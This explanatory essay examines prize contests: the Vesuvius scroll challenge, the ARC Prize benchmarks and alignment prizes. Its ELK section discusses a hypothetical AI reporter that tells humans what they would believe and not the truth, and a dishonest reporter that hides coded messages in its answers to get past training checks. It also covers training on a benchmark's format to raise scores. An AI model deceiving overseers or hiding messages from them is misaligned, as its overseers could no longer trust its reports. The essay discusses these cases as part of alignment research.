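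Outside contestants have since had more success with unread scrolls. In October 2026 the organisers paid $50,000 each for the first letters from PHerc. 343 and PHerc. 306B. In November three more awards went to Jeff and David Chen for PHerc. 846A, Brian Koenders for PHerc. 846B and Priyank Aranke for PHerc. 211. The Chens' text includes the phrase "of this man". Contestants had by then claimed five of the ten First Letters prizes announced in Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*.

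Payments now range from $250 for fixing a bug to $800,000 for reading a scroll.

| Payment | Amount | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly progress prizes | Usually $250 to $20,000, with $20,000 guaranteed for the best entry | Open-source work that helps people read the scrolls |
| Kaggle contests | $100,000 in 2023 and $200,000 awarded in 2026 | The best scores at detecting ink on fragments, then at locating papyrus surfaces |
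| First Letters | $50,000 a scroll | Ten letters within 4 square centimetres of an unread scroll |
| Title | $50,000 | The title of the scroll partly read in 2023 |
| 2027 Grand Prize | $1 million, with $800,000 for first place | A whole scroll unrolled and legible by 25 June 2027 |

### Racing and sharing

A single grand prize would have given teams good reason to hide their methods. The 2023 organisers doubted that one team would solve every part of the problem alone, so they required teams to publish their methods to win the smaller prizes.

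Small progress prizes persuade some teams to publish their methods more easily than others. Suppose a leading team has a 30% chance of winning $700,000, and publishing its method would cut that to 20%. Publishing would cost the team $70,000 on average, so a $10,000 progress prize isn't enough. A team whose chance would fall from 2% to 1% would lose only $7,000 on average and should accept. Small prizes therefore work mainly on teams that don't expect to win, or early in a contest, when nobody has much of a lead.

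Getting a leader to share takes a larger payment. Farritor's $40,000 might not have been enough if he had been sure of keeping his lead. But Handmer had already published the crucial clue and Nader was getting clearer images by another method, and a secret isn't worth much if rivals will soon discover it. Netflix also required its leaders to publish in return for annual progress prizes, though these were a smaller share of the final purse.

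In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) study whether a sponsor should announce a success as soon as it happens. In their model, nobody knows whether the problem can be solved, and teams learn from their rivals' results. If the whole purse goes to the first team to succeed, the sponsor does best to announce that success immediately. But the sponsor can sometimes get more innovation by hiding all results until the deadline and dividing the purse equally among every team that succeeded. Under simple conditions, this is the best contest.

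For example, suppose two teams compete for $1 million and think there is an even chance that the problem is solvable. If it is, each attempt has a 60% chance of working. Each team can make two attempts, at $90,000 per attempt, and both teams fail on their first.

In a public contest, each team knows that both have failed, and the chance that the problem is solvable drops to about 14%. Even if the rival gives up, a second attempt is worth only about $83,000, so both teams stop. In a hidden contest with a shared purse, each team knows only about its own failure, so it puts that chance at 29%. A team that succeeds will probably have to share the purse, but on average it keeps 58%. A second attempt is then worth about $99,000, and both teams continue. This raises the sponsor's chance of getting a solution from 42% to almost 49%.

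Hiding the results without splitting the prize makes matters worse. After a team fails once, its rival may already have won the whole prize, so a second attempt is worth at most $69,000.

In this model, teams learn only whether a rival has succeeded and can't build on the rival's method. The Vesuvius Challenge gets much of its benefit from teams building on each other's methods, so the case for secrecy applies to it only weakly. The model is more useful for explaining why a long silence discourages people. A sponsor can break the silence by paying for a milestone, and *Designing Dynamic Contests* finds that intermediate awards can spread news about the state of a contest. When the organisers announced the first word in October 2023, every team learned that the scans contained readable ink, which even the organisers had been unsure of until then.

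### Paying for steps that lead nowhere

A progress prize can also reward work that nobody will be able to use. The amount of text recovered depends on every stage, so a team that traces 80% of a scroll and can read the ink on half of that gets 40% of the text. Improving the tracing to 100% raises the total to 50%. If no model can detect the ink, even perfect tracing recovers no text. The organisers admit that when no ink appears they often can't tell which stage failed, so they can't be sure which improvement to pay for.

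The first Kaggle contest came close to this kind of failure. It paid $100,000 for models that worked well on fragments but apparently not at all on scrolls, until Nader found a way to adapt them. The second, on locating papyrus surfaces, was more immediately useful. Vesuvius Challenge's *The hard parts are getting clearer* (2026) reports that the contest's methods, combined with new data, opened up many regions that had seemed impossible. They still failed where the papyrus was most tightly packed or twisted, and those regions are common.

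First Letters prizes are less likely to pay for a dead end because an entrant has to complete every stage, if only on four square centimetres, about 0.02% of a full-sized scroll. But entrants choose the area, and the easiest patch may not be representative of the rest. The title prize had a similar limitation. Johnson told Understanding AI that the team had unrolled that part of the scroll mostly by hand, so the $60,000 bought a valuable piece of text but not much progress towards automatic unrolling.

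For the monthly prizes, the organisers look for evidence that people use a tool, and they discourage fixes for faults that rarely matter in practice. Domenico Russo won two awards of $5,000 in autumn 2026 for versions of an ink model, and most First Letters entrants now use the latest version. The organisers have also paid for well-documented failure. In August 2026 Lutfiya Miller and Chris Müller received $1,000 for publishing their commands, costs and mistakes from an attempt on PHerc. 826. They didn't win the First Letters prize, but other teams can avoid the same errors.

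The guaranteed $20,000 a month is harder to justify. In June 2026, before the guarantee began, the organisers found only $3,000 worth of work to reward. They must now pay at least $20,000 even in a month like that. The guarantee may attract enough good work to be worthwhile, but the organisers can't judge that from the amount they pay out.

Near misses are also hard to value at the time. The two tracing teams that fell short in 2024 shared $60,000, and both turned out to be good investments. Hendrik Schilling, from one team, developed the tracing software later used on PHerc. 1667. Paul Henderson, from the other, fitted a single spiral to the whole scroll, a method the organisers now suggest as a starting point for the 2027 prize.

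In 2023 the organisers paid tracers salaries instead of offering prizes for traced sheets, a decision they describe as somewhat controversial at the time. Nobody could yet detect ink inside a scroll, so there was no good way to tell whether a tracing was accurate enough to be useful. Paying by area would have encouraged fast, careless work. Tracing was also tedious and slow to learn, and people were unlikely to do it for months without knowing whether they would be paid. The organisers published the salaried tracers' sheets for every team to use. In 2024, when entrants could test a tracing by looking for ink on it, the monthly prizes included a few small awards for new sheets, such as $2,500 to Johnson that April.

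## Does winning the prize mean the research goal was reached?

The Vesuvius Challenge pays people to recover text from the scrolls, and its sponsors want that text. The ARC Prize pays for solved puzzles, but nobody needs the solutions. Its founders want machines that learn new tasks as efficiently as people do, and they use the puzzles as a proxy for that ability. Four teams passed the target score in 2026, so it is now possible to ask how close their systems come to learning that efficiently.

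### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019, along with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an AGI as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves problems nobody designed or trained it for.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grids might each contain several blue shapes, and the rule might be to turn the largest one red. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours.

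The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. A program with an independent 99% chance of getting each cell right would solve a 20-by-20 grid less than 2% of the time, so guessing almost never works.

The puzzles require no language or general knowledge, only ideas that children learn before about age four, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle has its own rule, which is meant to make preparation useless. Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained volunteers had solved. Up to ten people attempted each one, so a typical person would probably not solve them all.

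### Four conditions in one

To reach the target, an entrant had to score 85% on puzzles nobody outside the foundation had seen. ARC-AGI-2 has 240 hidden puzzles. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) explains that the foundation uses 120 "semi-private" puzzles to test commercial models over the internet, which sends the puzzles to the companies' computers. The other 120 stay on the contest's own machines and are used to decide the prizes.

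A test of 120 puzzles is small. Roelofs and colleagues suggested at least 10,000 examples for an ordinary machine-learning contest. If each puzzle is an independent trial, a program that would solve 82% of such puzzles in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 85% on this test. But writing thousands of puzzles with different rules would be very expensive, and the organisers would also have to test them on people.

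The entry also had to run without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, in no more than 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) estimates that within these limits Qwen3.8-27B, an open model (one that anyone can download), can generate about 21 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. That is roughly 62,000 for each grid the entry has to complete. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on a single ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens.

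Finally, entrants had to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. ARC Prize's 2026 rules require teams to publish before they learn their official private scores, so a team can't wait to see whether its method is valuable before deciding whether to share it.

### Three years of results

The 1,430 teams in the 2024 contest raised the best private score on ARC-AGI-1 from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI had the highest score but chose not to publish its code, which made it ineligible for a prize. The ARChitects won first place with 53.5%.

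In 2025 the foundation switched to ARC-AGI-2, and scores dropped. The best of the 1,455 teams, NVARC, solved 24% of the puzzles. It had trained its system on large numbers of artificial puzzles, and the system continued training on the examples in each hidden puzzle during the test.

The foundation announced the next results on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, well above the target even allowing for the test's small size.

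The prize for passing 85% had shrunk in the meantime. Under ARC Prize's 2025 rules, up to five teams that reached the threshold would have shared a $700,000 Grand Prize. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* divides the same total into $275,000 for the highest scores, $275,000 for a Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and $150,000 for a Bonus Prize. Only the Bonus Prize requires reaching 85%.

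Faisal says that reaching the threshold unlocked the Grand Prize, but under these rules it released only the bonus. Faisal also reports that the four teams shared the bonus, although the rules promised it to the first eligible solution. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Chen as the winner of the Grand Prize, a prize that would account for most of the roughly $450,000 Faisal says Chen received.

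According to an earlier version of *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the foundation expected 2026 to be the last year of official competition on these puzzles, so it would award the Grand Prize whether or not anyone reached the 85% threshold. By the final version, judges were choosing the winner by the quality of the explanation, which is closer to what a sponsor looking for new ideas wants.

### Why the best models could not win

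Commercial models had passed the same threshold much earlier. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The contest on ARC-AGI-1 had ended the month before, and nobody had come close to the target. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July, when the bonus was still unclaimed.

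These models were ineligible because entries had no internet access, and the models' owners don't publish them but run them on their own computers. Many of the early high scores were also expensive. In late 2025, NVARC scored 24% at about $0.20 a puzzle, or $48 for all 240 hidden puzzles. ARC Prize reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% at about $31 a puzzle by adding software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. At that price, the hidden puzzles would cost over $7,000.

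Eligibility limits like these are part of the win condition, and they change what the sponsor gets for its money. The publication rule fits the ARC Prize's purpose, because one of the foundation's stated goals is to make progress towards AGI openly available. Without the rule, the foundation might have paid a large company for a model the company would have built anyway and kept secret.

The hardware limit matches the research goal less well. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats efficiency as part of intelligence, so it makes sense to exclude systems that succeed by spending a lot of money on each puzzle. But the limit applies only during the test. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns how efficiently a system learns, and a team could spend any amount on training beforehand or start from a model that a company had trained at great expense.

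*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes such an entry. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 352 gigabytes, but the contest's four processors have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, so Frieder removed parts of the model and compressed much of the rest to three bits per parameter. Several agents running on the model then wrote and tested small programs to transform the grids, and another agent inspected their work and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

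This is impressive engineering, and anyone who wants to run a large model cheaply can learn from it. But it may not have brought the foundation much closer to the new ideas it was looking for. At the end of 2025, Chollet and colleagues wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85%, while matching people's efficiency still required new science. The 2026 results are consistent with that.

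Some of the rise from 24% to 91% also came from the work of companies that were not competing for the prize. When the foundation tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, it scored 42.4%, well above the previous year's winner, though it did not have to work within the contest's limits. Teams in 2026 could start from models like this. The prize probably encouraged them to make the models cheaper to run and to publish their methods, but not all of the models' existing abilities came from the prize.

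The foundation also offered separate prizes for papers, and these seem to have brought in more of the research it wanted. In 2025 it paid $50,000 for the best paper, twice as much as for the highest score. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won with a network of only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. The network solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% of ARC-AGI-2, so it would not have won much for its score. Third prize went to CompressARC, a tiny network that learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2 without any earlier training, which is much closer to learning efficiently in Chollet's sense.

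### One model, two scores

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with simple video games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the standard. If that person takes h actions to finish a level and the program takes a, the program scores

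(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1. A program that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% of the credit for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

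| GPT-6 Astra's effort setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for about $26,000 | 98.6% for about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for about $41,000 | 99.9% for about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% for about $48,000 | 98.4% for about $19,000 |

The adapter also cost less, because a model that retains its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it. OpenAI had complained about such repetition in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

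Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. This seems reasonable. A person forced to forget everything except a page of notes between moves would also play badly, so the adapter score is probably better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies under the same conditions.

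The choice between the standard harness and an adapter can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. The foundation's *Results* gives Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter.

Prize entrants write their own harnesses, so the contest measures a whole system, not just a model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists a $700,000 prize for the first eligible agent to score 100%, and the prize carries over to the next year if nobody wins. To score 100%, an agent must match the human standard on every level. If it takes 21 actions where the person took 20, it loses 9% of the credit for that level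 and can't win the prize. The best entry in 2026, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so the prize remains unclaimed even though a commercial model has scored 100%.

### A familiar format

Keeping the puzzles private prevented models from memorising the answers, but models could still become familiar with that kind of puzzle. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the foundation noticed that the model called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the instructions contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

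The foundation concluded that this familiarity was helping models solve both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it could not tell how much, or whether the companies had intended this. A model that knows 3 means green still has to work out the rule of a new puzzle, but its knowledge suggests that it had practised on many similar ones. That matters because the test is meant to measure how well a model copes with something unfamiliar. Comparing public and private scores, as Roelofs and colleagues did, can't detect this problem, because practice on the format raises both.

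ARC Prize responded by replacing the test with ARC-AGI-3, the first major change of format since 2019. The foundation keeps some of the new test's games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. This will presumably work only until companies have trained models on enough similar games.

### What Netflix used

Netflix also got its target score but found limited use for the winning method. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, gave the company's account in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 Stars* (2012). After the first Progress Prize, Netflix started using two of the methods in BellKor's blend. One was matrix factorisation, which gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network. A blend of the two had an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.5% better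 than Cinematch.

Even these needed work, because the contestants had built them for 100 million ratings that never changed, while Netflix had over 5 billion and received more every day. The engineers later tested some of the new methods from the final winning blend, but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the effort of putting them into service. By then Netflix was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming films. It could see what customers watched, so predicting their star ratings had become less important.

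Netflix therefore got about three-quarters of its 10% target from two methods it had seen within a year, through a $50,000 prize. The $1 million presumably helped attract the teams that found them, so the rest of the money was not wasted. But the last part of the target took nearly two more years and produced little that the company wanted. A limit on running time, like the ARC Prize's, might have discouraged teams from blending hundreds of models, but it would also have made the contest harder to win.

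### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong in saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, because Netflix made prediction error a target and still got better predictions. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when people optimize for it.

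In the regressional form, the score is partly luck or some other irrelevant quality, and picking the highest score also picks the most luck. Suppose an entry's score is its true value T plus an independent error E, both normally distributed. If an entry scores s points above average, its true value should exceed the average by

s × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

where var means variance. If T and E each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 1,000 entries should score about 45 points above average, but only about 23 of those points are real. The top entry is still the sponsor's best choice. It is just not as good as it looks.

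In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the aim over the usual range but not beyond it. Reducing a large prediction error probably improved Netflix's recommendations, but removing the last hundredth of a star of error made little difference to what customers chose to watch.

The causal form is more relevant to ARC. People who reason well tend to solve the puzzles, so a high score is good evidence that a person who has never seen one before reasons well. But raising a program's score won't necessarily make it reason better. Practice on millions of artificial puzzles could improve the score without improving anything else.

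In the adversarial form, people exploit the measure for their own goals. Examples include an entrant who attacks a leaderboard with random guesses and a company that trains a model on a benchmark to get a better headline.

A sponsor has to know which of these problems it has, because the remedies differ. More test puzzles would reduce the luck in an ARC score, and sealing the answers stops entrants from extracting them through the leaderboard. Neither would help if practice on the format had raised scores without improving reasoning. The sponsor can only find that out by testing the same program on a different kind of task.

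### Moving target or series of measurements?

The foundation has now tried three tests, and commercial models have passed 85% on all of them.

| Version | Released | First known commercial score above 85% | Best score in the prize contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | 55.5% in 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | By June 2026 | 91.25% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, with a provider adapter | 72.56% in 2026 |

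To a critic, the founders seem to keep moving the target. They present each version as a test of something machines lack, then announce that something else is missing when a machine passes. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* takes roughly this view, treating ARC as one more benchmark that developers learned to beat. It reports an observer's objection that Poetiq's method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver was specialised, but the broader system behind it was designed for general use.

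Chollet replies that no single version of the test was supposed to show whether AGI had arrived. He has written that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, replacing a beaten test is part of the measurement. The claim is also more testable than critics suggest, because the founders could try to write a new test and fail.

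The series has been informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. These intervals don't measure progress cleanly, because the tests differ in difficulty and companies paid more attention to the later ones. But the ARC-AGI-3 results help to answer the worry about practice. If models had only learned to solve coloured grids, they should have struggled with games that need exploration and memory. At first they did. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that gap came from the harness, and within two months GPT-6 had almost closed it. This suggests that the ability was more general than the critics feared, though OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 on similar games.

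The case for the benchmark is therefore stronger than the case for the prize. All the winning solutions are public, and researchers submitted 90 papers in 2025, up from 47 the year before. Both are benefits for a sponsor who wanted open research, but the fastest progress came from companies that were ineligible for the money and had far stronger reasons to build better models. The four teams that passed 85% showed that a cheap, open system could match results that expensive, closed ones had reached several months earlier.

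The foundation doesn't take the 2026 scores to mean that AGI has arrived. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks may be a better proxy for what its founders want, but they could be much harder to score. Many ordinary people might also fail them, and then a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacked an ability people have.

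## What happened when prizes were offered for alignment research?

Most sponsors of alignment prizes have asked experts to read the entries and pick the best, because there are no known answers to check entries against, as there are for the puzzles the ARC Prize's founders write. None of these contests has solved a major alignment problem, but several produced useful work, and their organisers and entrants have been unusually open about what went wrong.

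### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than people. Entries could be any length and address technical, philosophical or strategic questions, but entrants had to post them publicly within two months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and had the final say. The rules described the judging as subjective and set no standard except that entries be new and contribute to understanding alignment.

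The response was much better than the organisers had hoped. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, report that they received over 40 entries, tripled the purse to $15,000 and shared it among six winners. The first prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, for a blog post on how proxies fail. He and David Manheim later developed it into their paper on the four forms of Goodhart's law. The judges also paid $2,000 to John Maxwell because they found the philosophical ideas behind his proposal intriguing, although they weren't fans of the proposal overall, a distinction that a scoring program could not have made.

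Garrabrant said that his post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to write his later posts. This is only one person's account, but sponsors rarely get such direct evidence that a prize caused a piece of research.

The organisers ran three more rounds.

| Round | Entries | Winning entries | Paid | Average per entry |
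|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, late 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2, early 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | About $400 |
| 3, to mid-2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | About $830 |
| 4, late 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The retrospective *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* puts the total at $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters. If money had been the main attraction, the improving odds should have drawn people back. One organiser said in the discussion under *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but the prize had little, and had less each time the number of entries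 fell. A participant suggested that about 30 people had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were and given up.

### Paying people who already had the time

Another commenter, who worked on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest, said that as far as he could see, all the winners either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. He hadn't entered because he had a job and expected to need about a month to produce anything good enough.

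Alexander Turner, who won in the third and fourth rounds, replied that this didn't describe him. During the third round he was taking courses and doing research on designing molecules. He worked on his alignment idea for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months, and also thought about it on walks and in class. A second piece took him about 13 hours. The remark was slightly too strong, but most of the money seems to have gone to people who were already in a position to do the work.

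The same complaint had come up in the second round, when Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize for a 67-page paper. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners*, a reader asked why a prize meant to stimulate new work should reward a long paper that was already under way. In the earlier calculation's terms, *a* was almost equal to *w*. Christiano apparently replied that he wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money. He also thought that a rule against rewarding work that would have happened anyway would push every winner to pretend that the prize had made the difference. That is a good argument against such a rule, but it doesn't show that the prize was a good way to get more research.

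Others defended the prize, arguing that it needed more time. If a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, a new prize will at first go to those already working on alignment. Other talented people might retrain and compete once they trusted that the funding would continue, but that could easily take more than a year. The organisers stopped after four rounds, before this argument could be tested, partly because they didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

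The prize prompted at least one other substantial piece of work. Vanessa Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably not have written her essay on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, or would have written it much later, because she disliked publishing anything without non-trivial theorems. The approach uses the mathematical theory of learning to study what an AI system can be guaranteed to do. ALTER, a research organisation, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to this programme by October 2023, with the possibility of a job.

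By the end, the organiser who had suggested closing the prize thought the money would be better spent on bringing in more people. He wrote that beginners need gradual rewards, so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's next contest had a much narrower subject. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out a problem that the Alignment Research Center, the small organisation he ran, considered central to alignment. (The Center has no connection with the ARC Prize.)

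"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system defends a diamond in a vault. The owner watches through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might let a robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have modeled the camera filming a picture. Getting the system to report such facts is the problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

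An obvious solution is to add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can grade its answers only for scenes they understand, so they have to train it on those and hope it stays honest on the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that could result. A direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

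| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| The robber takes it and fools the camera | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training examples come only from the first two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores. When the human labellers make mistakes, the honest reporter can score lower than the other. If they mislabel 20 of 1,000 scenes, a direct translator will agree with 980 of their labels, while a human simulator that has learned to make the same mistakes will agree with all 1,000.

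The Center studied the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. For example, the builder might have a person operate the vault to try to fool other people, then label what really happened. A reporter that copies an ordinary onlooker would get some of these answers wrong. The breaker can respond with a reporter that copies the best reasoning any human could do from the video. This reporter would notice every trick a human operator could think of, but would miss a trick that relied on physics no human knows.

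To win a round, the breaker must describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that worked on systems about as capable as people might fail soon after systems became more capable, leaving too little time to develop another.

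### Winning by forcing a new counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center opened a prize competition to everyone. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that survived all the published counterexamples, so that the judges had to think of a new counterexample to defeat it. Entrants didn't have to solve the whole problem. The Center listed nine awkward features that the predictor and the world might have, and a method had to work even if all nine were present, unless the entrant gave reasons why they couldn't be. If several people sent in similar ideas, the judges could post a counterexample that later entrants also had to overcome, so an idea that would have won $5,000 in January might win nothing in February.

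This rule made judging more disciplined than in an essay contest. A judge who rejected a proposal had to describe a specific way it could fail, which the entrant could examine and dispute. But the test is much better at rejecting bad methods than at recognising a good one, because if the judges can't find a counterexample, the method may be sound or they may not have thought hard enough.

The judges also had to consider whether a counterexample was new. Several entrants suggested penalising the reporter for consulting too many parts of the predictor. The Center's counterexample to one version had the same structure as one in the original report but wasn't technically identical, and the judges found it unclear whether the proposal deserved a prize. They mostly didn't have to decide, because the proposals contained other ideas that took more work to defeat.

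One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and gets faster each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so no viewer could notice it. Very little has changed between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, so a direct translator would give nearly the same answers to both, whereas a human simulator would suddenly switch from "No" to "Yes". Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

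The Center's counterexample was a predictor that stores what it knows as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change sharply. The penalty could therefore favour the human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covered 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, including $20,000 for Marks. By the end of the contest, according to the center's *ELK prize results*, the judges had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

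The judges were pleased with the quality of the entries, some of which contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the Center had already considered, and the judges had not expected so many people to arrive at the same ideas. The largest family of winning proposals, which involved 18 people, required the reporter's answers to be useful to another AI system. For example, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission* makes the predictor depend on the reporter's answers, so that a reporter that simulated a human would lose information the predictor needs.

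A dishonest reporter can get around this by hiding messages in its answers. If it could do so through its choice of words alone, the Center considered the proposal too easy to break and gave it only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked that route, so the Center had to imagine a reporter that invents details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon, and uses them as a code. Those entrants won prizes because breaking their proposals required a further assumption about the world.

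The entries were similar because the entrants had read the same long report and followed its hints, so the 197 proposals were worth far fewer than 197 independent attempts. This illustrates the weakness of crowds described earlier. The judges also admitted that they made many "fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and had no time to correct their mistakes.

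The contest's main purpose was probably recruitment, and it did poorly as a way of buying a solution. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the Center's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that it existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". The Center then had two researchers and worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education, spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the problem and produced proposals that would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. A researcher at the Center suggested that a newcomer with a technical degree who could do something similar in about 30 hours would be a pretty good fit for alignment research.

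The overlap between entries mattered much less for recruitment, because someone who independently reaches an idea that took the Center's researchers months has shown real ability, even though the idea is no use to the Center. The results came out too early to show how many entrants became researchers. The Center's next paper was about how to reason when quantities are presumed independent until there is evidence that they are related. The Center described this kind of reasoning as central to its approach to ELK, but none of the families of winning proposals was built on it.

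### Tasks on which larger models do worse

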